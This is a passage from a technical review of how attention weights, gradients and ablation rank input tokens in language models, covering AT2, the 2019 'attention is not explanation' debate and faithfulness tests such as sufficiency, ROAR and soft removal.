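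In the football example, one head might give "21" a weight of 0.6 and "Chargers" 0, while another gives "21" 0 and "Chargers" 0.8. Averaging the two heads ranks "Chargers" first, with 0.4 against 0.3. Coefficients of 0.9 for the first head and 0.1 for the second rank "21" first, with 0.54 against 0.08.

The coefficients are learned from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, Cohen-Wang and colleagues made 32 random selections of the tokens, keeping each token with probability one half and masking the others in every head. For each selection, they recorded the logit of the original response's probability. The predicted logit is the sum of the remaining tokens' scores, as in ContextCite's linear surrogate. Training adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the predicted and measured logits.

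They tested AT2 on summaries and answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and on how a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model used its own reasoning in its final response. As in the tests of ContextCite, they removed either the top-scoring sources (five in this case) or a random selection. AT2 consistently beat both averaged attention and a gradient score, and it performed about as well as surrogates fitted to each text using many ablations. This held even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaged attention did poorly. On the football report, the token with the highest averaged attention seemed arbitrary, while AT2's scores resembled those from 256 ablations.

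AT2's training starts with equal coefficients for all heads, which is the same as averaging them, so its advantage over averaging comes entirely from weighting the heads differently. The attention weights of some heads already contained the information needed to predict the effects of ablation, but averaging across heads obscured it. Whether attention explains a model's behavior, a question disputed since 2019, can therefore depend on which heads one reads.

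The useful heads are in different places in different models. In Phi-3.5-mini, the largest coefficients were concentrated in the middle layers, while in the Llama and DeepSeek models they were spread more evenly. The coefficients therefore have to be learned again for each new model, but may not have to be for each new task. Coefficients learned from a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, and coefficients learned on tokens also worked for sentences.

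Training AT2 takes about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite needs about 32 per text, so AT2 requires less computation overall after roughly 2,000 texts. Once trained, AT2 scores a text in less than half the time of one forward pass and less than an eighth of the time of a backward pass. These times include recomputing the attention weights, which is necessary because fast implementations such as FlashAttention don't store them.

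Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used AT2 to shorten the context for 4,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question came with several passages, only two of them relevant. The model first answered using all the passages, AT2 scored them by their influence on that answer, and the model answered again using only the highest-scoring ones. The second answers matched the correct ones better, and AT2 improved them more than averaged attention or ContextCite's method with 32 ablations did. Giving the model just the two relevant passages also worked much better than giving it everything, so removing distractions helps on this dataset.

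The test supports using AT2 to choose passages, but it provides little evidence about deleting words within them. In this test, AT2 had also learned its coefficients from HotpotQA itself. The procedure needs a complete answer before it can prune anything, so it improves the second answer but doesn't save the computation for the first.

The AT2 paper acknowledges two further limits. Attention helps produce the whole distribution of possible next words, so if a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to the evidence for both, whichever word it writes. AT2 also gives each source a single score, so like leave-one-out and linear surrogates, it can't represent interactions between sources.

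## Where the three measures disagree and why

Attention weights, gradients and ablation can rank the same tokens in three different orders, even within a single attention head. Suppose a head reads "film not good" after a start-of-text marker, and each token's value is a single number, positive if it points toward a favorable review. The start marker, "film", "not" and "good" have weights of 0.60, 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15 and values of 0, 1, −8 and 4. The head's output *o* is the weighted sum:

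$$o = 0.60 \times 0 + 0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times (-8) + 0.15 \times 4 = 0.4$$

Now let token *i*, with weight *a<sub>i</sub>* and value *v<sub>i</sub>*, fade out by an amount *w* that runs from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), while the other tokens take over the weight it gives up. The output becomes

$$o(w) = \frac{o - w\,a_i v_i}{1 - w\,a_i}$$

The slope of this curve at *w* = 0 is the gradient, and the change over the whole curve is the exact effect of deletion:

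$$\left.\frac{do}{dw}\right|_{w=0} = -a_i(v_i - o), \qquad o(1) - o = \frac{-a_i(v_i - o)}{1 - a_i}$$

Both give the change in the output as the token disappears, so their signs are the reverse of a leave-one-out effect.

| | Attention weight | Value | Gradient | Effect of deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | 0.60 | 0 | +0.24 | +0.60 |
| film | 0.20 | 1 | −0.12 | −0.15 |
| not | 0.05 | −8 | +0.42 | +0.44 |
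| good | 0.15 | 4 | −0.54 | −0.64 |

Attention ranks the start marker as the most important token, followed by "film", "good" and "not". The absolute sizes of the gradients rank "good" first, then "not", the start marker and "film". The absolute sizes of the deletion effects also rank "good" first, but then the start marker, "not" and "film".

"Not" receives the least attention, but its extreme value gives it a large effect. The start marker contributes nothing to the sum, yet deleting it raises the output from 0.4 to 1.0 because its weight shifts to the three words. The gradient understates the effect of this deletion by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.60), or 2.5, compared with only 1.05 for "not".

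A program that shortens text would normally leave the start marker in place. Among the three words, gradients and deletions both give the order "good", "not", "film", while attention still puts "film" first. Multiplying each attention weight by the size of the corresponding value gives 0.6 for "good", 0.4 for "not" and 0.2 for "film", the same order as the other two measures.

None of these scores predicts the effect of deleting several words at once. Deleting "not" and "good" together changes this head's output by only −0.15, because their effects largely cancel. Deleting "film" alone changes it by the same amount, so the two cuts seem equally harmless when judged by this head's output.

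The gradient also depends on which variable it is taken with respect to. If the attention weights are held fixed, the derivative of the output with respect to a token's value is the attention weight itself, so it would reproduce the attention ranking. Two researchers who both report "the gradient" can therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether it agrees with attention.

### The 2019 dispute over attention

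Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, measured how well the rankings agree in the text classifiers and question-answering models of the time. Their main model was a BiLSTM, a network that reads a text forward and backward and produces a vector for each word. Each vector can contain information from the whole text. A single attention layer weighted these vectors, and the model based its answer on their weighted sum. Each text therefore had one set of attention weights, whereas a current language model produces hundreds.

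Jain and Wallace compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is the share of token pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In the example with four tokens, τ is 0.67 between gradients and deletions, 0 between attention and deletions, and −0.33 between attention and gradients. The table shows some of their averages, giving a range where the two classes in a dataset differed. The averaging model processes each word separately before the attention layer combines them.

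| | Attention and gradients, BiLSTM | Attention and gradients, averaging model | Attention and leave-one-out, BiLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB movie reviews | 0.37 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.30–0.31 |
| 20 Newsgroups (hockey or baseball) | 0.08–0.13 | 0.65–0.66 | 0.05–0.14 |
| Hospital records (type of anemia) | 0.42–0.43 | 0.81 | 0.42–0.44 |
| Questions about CNN articles | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Some of the averaging model's advantage comes from how Jain and Wallace computed the gradient. They held the attention weights fixed when they differentiated, so in that model each word's gradient is its attention weight times a factor for the word. But attention also agreed much better with leave-one-out effects in the averaging model, by about 0.375 on average, and those effects don't depend on the gradient. The likelier explanation, which Jain and Wallace suggest, is that a BiLSTM's attention weight applies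 to a vector that mixes many words, while a heat map displays the weight as if it belonged to one of them.

In "Attention is not Explanation", Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights mattered to a model's prediction. They first shuffled each text's weights 100 times and recorded the median change in the output. For a negative movie review in which the word "waste" stood out, the change was 0.006. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that changed a classifier's output by no more than 0.01, and often found weights that were almost completely different. If such weights produce the same prediction, they argued, a heat map of the original weights can't show why the model made it. The records of patients whom the model classified as diabetic were an exception. A few words in those records indicate the diagnosis, and moving attention off them changed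 the output.

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, asked the narrower question of whether attention identifies the important inputs to the attention layer itself. They set chosen attention weights to zero, rescaled the rest to add up to 1, and checked whether the classifier changed its decision. This is the same deletion as in the example above, but done after the model has mixed information from different words.

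In models that assigned attention weights to whole sentences, zeroing the highest weight changed the decision in only about 9 to 14 percent of documents. Zeroing a random sentence's weight changed it even less often, so a high weight carried information. But several sentences often supported the same decision, and any one of them was enough.

Serrano and Smith then removed items one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. Ranking by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight usually required fewer removals than ranking by the weights themselves. In every model that mixed words before attention, the gradient ranking required fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many documents as the attention ranking did. The example shows why, since the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to a weight is the token's value, which the weight leaves out.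 In models that didn't mix the words first, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Even the best ranking often required removing a large share of the items before the decision changed.

#### The case for attention

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected to the alternative attention weights that Jain and Wallace had found. A trained model computes its attention weights with a component that learned together with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace removed that component and adjusted the weights directly, separately for each text. An average movie review in their data has 179 words, so their search could adjust 179 numbers and had to preserve only one output. Its success is unsurprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce such weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter argued that a fair alternative is a complete model that makes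 the same predictions as the original but produces different weights from it on every text.

They also rejected the demand that an explanation be unique. If two sentences each show that a review is negative and a model relies on the first, then citing the first is a true explanation of its prediction, even though another model could have relied on the second. In their words, attention scores provide "*an* explanation; not *the* explanation."

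Some of the original tasks were poor tests. With every attention weight fixed at the same value, the model had an F1 score of 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups, against 0.942 with learned attention. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) When a model barely needs attention, training does little to direct it to the right words, which may help explain the very low correlations on that dataset. It isn't the whole explanation, because attention was equally unnecessary on a set of news articles where the correlation with gradients was 0.35 to 0.42.

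Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained rival models to match the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. On movie reviews, one rival scored 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, with attention that differed by 0.41 on a scale where 0.69 is the maximum. How much attention can change without lowering the score depends on the task. When the difference was pushed almost to the maximum, the score fell only to 0.888 on movie reviews, but it fell from 0.775 to 0.643 on identifying diabetes from patient records.

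Their most persuasive evidence came from a different test, in which they trained a simple network that sees each word without its context and used fixed attention weights. If the weights reflect which words matter, they should help even this network.

| Weights imposed on the simple network | Diabetes | Anemia | Single sentences | Movie reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
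| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Taken from the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Taken from a trained rival | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights worked better than those the simple network learned. The rival model made nearly the same predictions as the original, but its weights were worse than no weighting on single sentences and movie reviews. They matched the original's performance only on anemia, where the two models' attention differed less. Trained attention evidently identifies words informative about the answer, even if the same predictions are possible without it.

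This reply addresses the argument from rival weights but not the low correlations, which Wiegreffe and Pinter explicitly found convincing. The correlations are more relevant to shortening text, where the question is whether you can remove a word. The existence of other attention patterns that would have given the same answer doesn't settle that question.

#### Is low correlation just noise?

Kendall's τ counts every pair of words equally, including pairs in which neither word matters. Suppose two methods rank the same five words out of 100 at the top, in the same order, and rank the other 95 at random. Of the 4,950 pairs, the methods agree on all 485 that include a top word, and their agreements and disagreements on the rest cancel out on average. τ is then only about 0.10, roughly what Jain and Wallace found on 20 Newsgroups, even though the methods fully agree on the five words that matter.

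Jain and Wallace acknowledged this weakness and gave two reasons to doubt that it explains their results. Noise should lower the correlation between gradients and leave-one-out effects just as much, yet that correlation was higher than attention's correlation with either measure, by 0.2 to 0.25 on average. Noise should also affect the averaging model, where attention agreed well with the other measures.

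These reasons show that the order of the less important words isn't purely random, but they don't show that attention misses the most important words. Jain and Wallace left open the possibility that the methods agree on those, which would be enough for someone who wants to highlight the evidence for an answer. A program that cuts half of a text also has to rank the less important words, so the disagreement is a problem for it whatever the cause.

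A low correlation also doesn't show which method is wrong. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes later work by Neely and colleagues, who found little correlation among a range of methods, not just between attention and the others. They argued that agreement is a poor test because it assumes that one of the methods is close to ideal.

### Agreement in current language models

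Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026), in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models*, compared attention with gradients in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small transformer. For each token, they multiplied the attention it received by the length of its value vector and averaged over all heads and positions. The gradient score measured how strongly the logits at all later positions responded to a change in the token's embedding. After removing the average effect of a token's position, they found a Spearman correlation, a measure of agreement between rankings, of 0.635 over 85 documents. The correlation was 0.534 without the value vectors. Comparing one document's attention with another's gradients gave only 0.022, so the agreement depends on the particular text.

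For a single layer with fixed attention weights, the two scores are almost the same quantity. Head *h* contributes a matrix *J<sub>h</sub>* to the derivative, equal to its attention weight times the matrix that turns a token's vector *x* into what the head writes. Summed over the output positions *t*, the scores are proportional to

$$\text{attention: } \sum_t \sum_h \|J_h\, x\| \qquad\qquad \text{gradient: } \sum_t \Bigl\|\sum_h J_h\Bigr\|$$

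The attention score adds the sizes of the heads' contributions, while the gradient score adds the contributions first and then takes the size of the total. The two scores differ when heads cancel each other. In four trained models, the combined contribution was at most 17 percent smaller than it would be if the heads' contributions were at right angles to each other, so cancellation is a minor cause of disagreement in these models.

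Maiorca and colleagues also found that averaged attention depends mostly on the text rather than the model. Across 67 models, the correlation between one model's token scores and the average of the others was 0.87. Gradient scores from Mamba and RWKV-4, which have no attention mechanism, matched the transformers' attention about as well as a transformer's own gradients did. Both scores seem to reflect which words generally affect what comes later. But the comparison covered all later predictions together, so it doesn't show that attention is a good guide to the evidence for one particular answer.

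The correlation of 0.534 for plain attention is a Spearman correlation, so it can't be compared directly with the Kendall correlation of 0.37 that Jain and Wallace found for movie reviews. If scores follow a normal distribution, a Kendall correlation of 0.37 corresponds to a Spearman correlation of about 0.53. The texts, models and gradients also differ, so the match is partly a coincidence, but there is no sign here that plain attention agrees with gradients better than it did in 2019.

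In *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compare gradients with ablation in newer models. They gave the models descriptions of ethical conflicts, with or without a suggestion that the writer was in the wrong. They then trained a small module that edits the model's internal vector at each position to imitate the effect of adding or removing the suggestion. They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each edit contributed, and measured its actual effect by setting that edit alone to zero.

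For each text, they compared the two on the five positions with the largest scores and five random ones. The median Spearman correlation was 0.58 in Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the edits by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53. These correlations are much higher than the near-zero ones that You and colleagues reported for integrated gradients on BERT, but the test was easier. Half the positions were chosen for their high scores, and the path started from an ordinary run of the model instead of from empty embeddings. The experiment also scored edits to internal vectors, so it doesn't show how well integrated gradients predict the effect of deleting words.

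Attention agrees most closely with deletion when the heads are combined with learned weights. *Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) trained a small network to predict how probable a response remains after a reasoning token is deleted, using only the average attention the token receives in each head. With Llama 3.1 8B as the model and 200 math problems for training, the predicted and measured values had a Pearson correlation of 0.88 on 1,000 new problems. Like AT2's results, this shows that the attention weights contain the information, but extracting it required deletion experiments.

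*Thought Anchors* (2025) reports a surprising degree of shared structure across three measures of how important whole sentences are in reasoning chains. It also warns that a sentence's position distorts the attention-based measure, and that suppressing attention to a sentence gives the model unfamiliar input.

A passage's position can bias the methods in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues gave five models, from GPT-2 XL to Qwen2.5 7B, two passages with different answers to the same question. When the passages were long, ablation and integrated gradients tended to favor the later one and attention the earlier one, regardless of which the model had used. Swapping the passages did not change this pattern. In such cases, attention and ablation may correlate poorly because both are wrong, in opposite directions.

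### Causes of disagreement

Attention sinks increase the disagreement among all three measures. They put a nearly irrelevant token at the top of the attention ranking, and they widen the gap between gradients and deletion. In a single head, those two differ by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), where *a* is the token's attention weight. The factor is 3.4 at a weight of 0.71, the average for the first token in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.01 for a word with a weight of 0.01. Leaving the sinks out of the comparison removes most of this effect.

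Attention weights still disagree with the other measures partly because they leave out the value vectors, as with "not" in the example. In Maiorca and colleagues' experiment, including the vectors' lengths moved the correlation about a fifth of the way from its value for plain attention to perfect agreement. Length alone can't show whether a token raises or lowers the output, so contribution weights also include direction.

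Mixing across layers is harder to correct. If *J<sub>l</sub>* is what layer *l* adds to the derivative, the derivative of a whole network with *L* layers is

$$J = (I + J_L)\cdots(I + J_2)(I + J_1) = I + \sum_l J_l + \text{products of two or more } J_l$$

The sum covers direct paths, on which a single head carries information from a token to the output position. The products cover indirect paths, which pass through other positions. Summed attention weights include only the direct paths, while gradients and ablation include both. Maiorca and colleagues argue that indirect paths are usually weaker, because a head reads only a small part of what another head has written, but they note that this need not hold for heads that have learned to work together.

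Im and colleagues found that in Gemma, the positions most responsible for the suggestion's influence included line breaks and indentation in the response. Runs of four spaces scored in the top 5 percent in 29.5 percent of their occurrences. The researchers replaced the original model's vectors at these filler tokens and at the question, and confirmed that those positions carried a substantial part of the influence. The spaces have no bearing on who was in the wrong, but the model had stored information there from words elsewhere. A high score for a position inside the network is therefore no reason to keep the token in the text.

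The effect of an ablation depends on the layer at which the tokens are removed. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* removed the same image tokens either before they entered the language model or at its layer 8. The later removal disturbed the final vectors 31 percent less on average and the predicted answers 58 percent less, presumably because other positions had already taken up some of the information. Only removal before the first layer corresponds to deleting a word from a prompt.

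Saturation can make gradients and ablation disagree. Suppose the layer after the example head caps its output at 0.3. The head's output of 0.4 is above the cap, so all four gradients are zero, but deleting "good" still lowers the result from 0.3 to −0.24. Saturation that affects every token equally shrinks the gradients without changing their order, but it distorts the ranking when only some tokens' effects pass through the saturated part of the network.

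Repeating a fact lowers the leave-one-out effect of each copy, while attention to all the copies may still be high. Redundancy also makes any fixed ranking unreliable once deletion begins. *From Token Importance to Conditional Removability* ranked the same group of image tokens by how much restoring each would help, first with only that group deleted and then with three quarters of all image tokens deleted. The two rankings correlated at 0.87 in LLaVA and 0.94 in Qwen3.5, but 31 and 20 percent of the tokens in the top quarter changed, respectively. Highly correlated rankings can therefore still lead to many different choices about which tokens to keep.

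Words that carry overlapping information can also change their order of importance from one model to another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten copies of DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, with slight random changes to the attention parameters. In ten test sentences, 14.5 percent of neighboring word pairs changed order across the copies when ranked by attention. The paper attributes this to shared meaning, as in "very good", and calls the evidence preliminary. Any two words with nearly equal scores could swap in the same way, so the experiment doesn't show that shared meaning is the cause.

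Finally, the methods may be measuring different things. Gradients and ablation need a target output, which attention weights don't have, and their rankings can differ because one researcher used a logit and another a log-probability. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four benchmarks in which the median rank correlations were below 0.5. It argues that such disagreement is informative only if the methods share a target, a baseline and a way of altering the input, which they often don't. It advises checking first that both methods explain the same output value and score the same units of text. This takes a few minutes and no further runs of the model, whereas separating saturation from redundancy requires new ablations.

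## Testing whether a ranking can be trusted

Disagreement between methods doesn't show which of them is wrong, so researchers test a ranking by removing tokens in ranked order and recording how the model's output changes. If removing the top-ranked tokens barely changes the output, the ranking is probably poor.

Asking people whether the highlighted words look right measures what Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls plausibility. Sun points out that an explanation can be persuasive without matching how the model reached its decision.

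### Four measures of faithfulness

Comprehensiveness is the loss from removing the top-ranked tokens, and sufficiency is the loss from keeping only those tokens. Later papers usually trace both tests to *ERASER* (2019), a collection of language tasks in which annotators marked the snippets that support each answer. Let *T<sub>k</sub>* be the *k* highest-scoring tokens of a text *x*, *R* the model's response, and *K* a list of values for *k*. In the version that Sun and colleagues use,

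$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl[\log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid x \setminus T_k)\bigr]$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\bigl[\log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid T_k)\bigr]$$

A faithful ranking has high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency, because sufficiency is a loss here.

Suppose a method ranks the four sentences of a context A, B, C, D, from most to least important. The response has a probability of 0.80 with all four sentences, 0.40 without A, and 0.10 without A and B. Its probability is 0.30 with only A, and 0.70 with only A and B. For *k* = 1 and 2, removing the top *k* sentences lowers the response's log probability by 0.69 and 2.08, so comprehensiveness, the average drop, is 1.39. Keeping only the top *k* sentences lowers it by 0.98 and 0.13, so sufficiency, again the average, is 0.56.

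The top-*k* drop, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues use to test AT2, is the loss from removal for a single value of *k*:

$$\text{top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(R \mid x) - \log p(R \mid x \setminus T_k)$$

In the example, the top-2 drop is 2.08. This measure depends only on which sentences a method puts in its top *k*, not on how it orders the rest.

The linear datamodeling score also takes the lower-ranked sentences into account. It draws random subsets *S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>m</sub>* of the sentences, adds up the importance scores τ of the sentences in each subset, and checks whether these sums put the subsets in the same order as the measured probabilities do. With ρ for the Spearman rank correlation,

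$$\text{LDS} = \rho\Bigl(\bigl\{p(R \mid S_j)\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m},\ \bigl\{\textstyle\sum_{i \in S_j} \tau_i\bigr\}_{j=1}^{m}\Bigr)$$

Suppose the scores of A, B, C and D are 3, 2, 1 and 0. The subsets AB, AC, BC and CD then have sums of 5, 4, 3 and 1. If the measured probabilities are 0.70, 0.35, 0.08 and 0.10, only the last two subsets are in the wrong order, and the correlation is 0.8.

This score can distinguish methods that produce the same ranking, because the sums depend on the sizes of the individual scores. It also shows that leave-one-out effects work poorly when a fact is repeated. For the prompt that gives a door code twice, these effects are all 0, so every subset has the same sum and the sums predict nothing. Giving each copy of the code a score of one half produces a correlation of 0.82 over the four possible subsets.

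Sufficiency is the closest of the four tests to shortening text, provided that it keeps about as much text as the program will. Hase and colleagues average sufficiency over retention rates of 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent. For long texts, Sun and colleagues keep only 1 to 5 percent of the tokens. A good result at 5 percent shows that a method finds the few words that carry the answer, but it is little evidence of how well the method would work in a program that deletes the least important third of a prompt.

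### Controls

Removing any tokens usually changes the output somewhat, so a test needs to compare a ranking with random scores. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan removed the highest-ranked tokens first, 5 percent at a time, and recorded how often Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer. The table shows the area under the resulting curve, where higher is better. Value zeroing, an ablation method, measures the effect of setting a token's representation to zero.

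| | Movie reviews | Single sentences | Yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 |
| Plain gradients | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 |
| Gradient times input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 |
| Attention, last layer | 0.257 | 0.331 | 0.239 |
| Value zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 |

On movie reviews, integrated gradients did no better than the random scores in the first row. Without that row, it would merely look weaker than attention. On questions about a passage, it did much better than attention, so a result on one task doesn't establish that a method is generally reliable.

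A second control is a ranking that ignores the model but follows an obvious pattern in the input. For images, *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) used a filter that detects edges. For text, the equivalent is a ranking by position alone, such as the last tokens first. Summed attention favors early tokens for arithmetic reasons, and questions often come at the end of a prompt, so a method can do well by tracking position. Swapping the order of the passages and repeating the test can also detect this.

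All methods must also remove the same number of tokens. The *k* in the top-*k* drop is a number of sentences, so a method that ranks long sentences highly removes more text and may cause a larger drop for that reason alone. Sun's thesis adjusts the number of removed tokens when it compares explanations made of single words with those made of pairs or spans. The test should also leave attention sinks in place, as Cunningham and Muça Cirone did.

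### The tests are themselves ablations

All four measures remove tokens and record the change in the output, which is also how ablation methods compute their scores. No method can therefore beat leave-one-out on a test that removes one token, if both use the same kind of removal and the same target output. Huang and Chan note that, in theory, no method should beat value zeroing in deletion tests that measure changes in probability. Their test counts changed answers instead, which weakens this advantage. On Mistral 7B, attention beat value zeroing on average, by 0.302 to 0.283.

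*The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) exploits this circularity by searching directly for the ranking that maximizes comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It uses beam search, which builds a ranking step by step and keeps only the most promising candidates. This beat every existing method tested, often by a large margin. Even the simplest version outperformed LIME, a popular surrogate method, and ran more than ten times faster. The paper concludes that for anyone who accepts these two measures, "there is really no reason not to use the beam search explainer directly."

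Like ablation, these tests also give the model unnatural inputs. When a text is reduced to its top five tokens, the model's reaction may reflect the broken input more than the importance of those tokens. A search that optimizes the measure could even find subsets that score well because of such reactions.

How much this matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how the model processed the intact text needs evidence that doesn't come from ablation. But shortening a prompt removes words anyway, so a sufficiency test with the same model, retention rate and form of deletion directly tests the intended use. The test still covers only the chosen target output and doesn't show whether the shortened text means the same as the original.

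### Retraining on reduced inputs

Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR ("remove and retrain"), an influential remedy for unnatural inputs. They ranked the pixels of every training and test image, replaced the top-ranked fraction with the average color, and trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. Because the new network was trained on such images, a drop in its accuracy is probably due to lost information.

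Replacing a random 90 percent of the pixels in ImageNet images lowered a classifier's accuracy from 76.7 percent to 0.5 percent. A network trained on images altered in this way reached 63.5 percent, so most of the original drop came from the unfamiliar input rather than the missing pixels.

They also built an artificial dataset with 16 features, only 4 of them informative, and tested the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless features first. Accuracy began to fall early without retraining, as if the ranking were good, but held steady with retraining until all 12 had been removed. When they applied ROAR to real images, gradients, integrated gradients and a third basic method were no better than random scores.

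ROAR tests a retrained network rather than the one that produced the scores, which is a problem for a user who wants to explain a particular model. If two features carry the same information, accuracy may not fall until both are removed. The procedure also requires a lot of computation. Hooker and colleagues generated 540 altered datasets and trained five networks on each. Training a large language model from scratch for every method and removal rate is impractical. Hase and colleagues trained once on reduced texts, which avoids the repeated training but not the other problems.

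A good ROAR result may not reflect the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) gives a counterexample in which an input consists of two coin flips and the correct label is the first. An explanation points to whichever flip the model relies on, which is the first in half the cases. Removing the flip it points to leaves the label recoverable in the other half. If the explanation is replaced with one that always points to the first flip, the label is never recoverable. The ROAR result therefore improves, although the explanation no longer contains any information about the model.

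The same thing happened with real images. Song and colleagues blurred the importance maps, which can't add information about the network, yet the ROAR result improved in 76 of 81 comparisons. Maps seem to score higher on ROAR when they remove pixels in solid blocks. On photographs of birds, retrained accuracy was 71 percent after they removed half of the pixels in a scattered pattern and 28 percent after they removed a random rectangle of the same size. ROAR may have a similar bias on text, since neighboring words often help to reconstruct a single missing word but not a missing paragraph.

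### Soft removal

Another reply to the problem of unnatural inputs is to avoid a hard cut between kept and removed tokens. Soft tests treat each importance score *s<sub>i</sub>*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, as a probability. For sufficiency, the test keeps the embedding of token *i* with probability *s<sub>i</sub>* and otherwise sets it to zero. For comprehensiveness, it does the reverse and keeps the embedding with probability 1 − *s<sub>i</sub>*. It then measures how far the next-token probabilities *p* have moved, using the Hellinger distance:

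$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_v \bigl(\sqrt{p_v} - \sqrt{p'_v}\bigr)^2}$$

With *H*<sub>0</sub> for the distance when all embeddings are zero, *H*<sub>keep</sub> for the distance when high-scoring tokens tend to stay, and *H*<sub>remove</sub> for the distance when they tend to go, the two measures are

$$\text{Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ H_0 - H_{\text{keep}})}{H_0}, \qquad \text{Soft-NC} = \frac{H_{\text{remove}}}{H_0}$$

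Higher is better for both. If *H*<sub>0</sub> is 0.8 and *H*<sub>keep</sub> is 0.2, Soft-NS is 0.75.

In January 2026, Huang and Chan identified a flaw in these measures. The sum of a method's scores is the expected number of tokens kept in the sufficiency test and removed in the comprehensiveness test, so larger scores tend to improve its results on both. Suppose one method scores two tokens at 0.81 and eight at 0.09, and another scores the same tokens at 0.9 and 0.3. Their rankings are identical, but in the sufficiency test the first keeps 2.3 tokens on average and the second keeps 4.2.

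On movie reviews with Llama 3.1 8B, random scores reached a Soft-NS of 0.132, beating all six established methods in the comparison. Random scores kept 80 words on average. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and reached 0.089, and value zeroing kept 8 and reached 0.032. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random scores, with 0.138, and it kept 62 words. Grad-ELLM multiplies each token's attention score and value vector by the gradient of the target logit with respect to the attention layer's output.

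Their correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, π. It raises all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

This never changes the ranking. In the ten-token example, α = 2 turns the second method's scores into the first's, so the two get the same result, as they should. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve.

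After the correction, every method beat random scores on average sufficiency across five datasets, for both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, but none was clearly best. Comprehensiveness distinguished the methods from random scores less well. On the larger Llama 3.1 70B, random scores (0.377) beat integrated gradients (0.366) but trailed attention (0.416) and Grad-ELLM (0.420). Grad-ELLM had the best average on all three models, but Huang and Chan tuned the number of layers it combines for each dataset and model using results from this same test, which may explain some of its lead.

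The corrected test still sets embeddings to zero, so its inputs remain unnatural. The methods also tended to outperform random scores only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the rankings put the top words in the wrong order or the models need more context to do the task. Either way, the result is a reason to be cautious about programs that delete most of a text.

### Texts in which the source of the answer is known

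A test can avoid ablation if researchers know in advance which part of the text the model used. ContextCite's test with planted instructions worked this way. In October 2025, Sun and colleagues built a larger framework using questions that a model answers one way from memory and another way when given a passage. For example, a model might know that the football club Newport County is based in Newport, while the passage places it in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, so a good method should give the passage high scores.

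The tests covered four situations: a passage that contradicts the model's memory, an irrelevant passage that contains a tempting wrong answer, two contradictory passages with different answers, and an irrelevant passage followed by a contradictory one. They used four datasets, whose passages averaged from 38 to about 700 tokens, and five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

Feature ablation replaced each token with padding, integrated gradients started from a text made only of padding, and the attention method used attention weights from one head in the last layer. Sun and colleagues added a fourth method, MechLight. It searches all layers for the head that most favors the model's answer over the competing one, and uses that head's attention weights as scores.

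One test checked whether the five highest scores in the passage show where the answer came from. Another measured how high the answer word ranked by averaging 1 divided by its rank, so ranks of 1, 2 and 10 would give 0.53. The table shows typical results for a single contradictory passage.

| | Uncertainty removed about passage or memory | Reciprocal rank of the answer word |
|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation | 20% | 0.18 |
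| Integrated gradients | about 9% | 0.31 |
| Attention | about 9% | 0.15 |
| MechLight | 17% | 0.35 |

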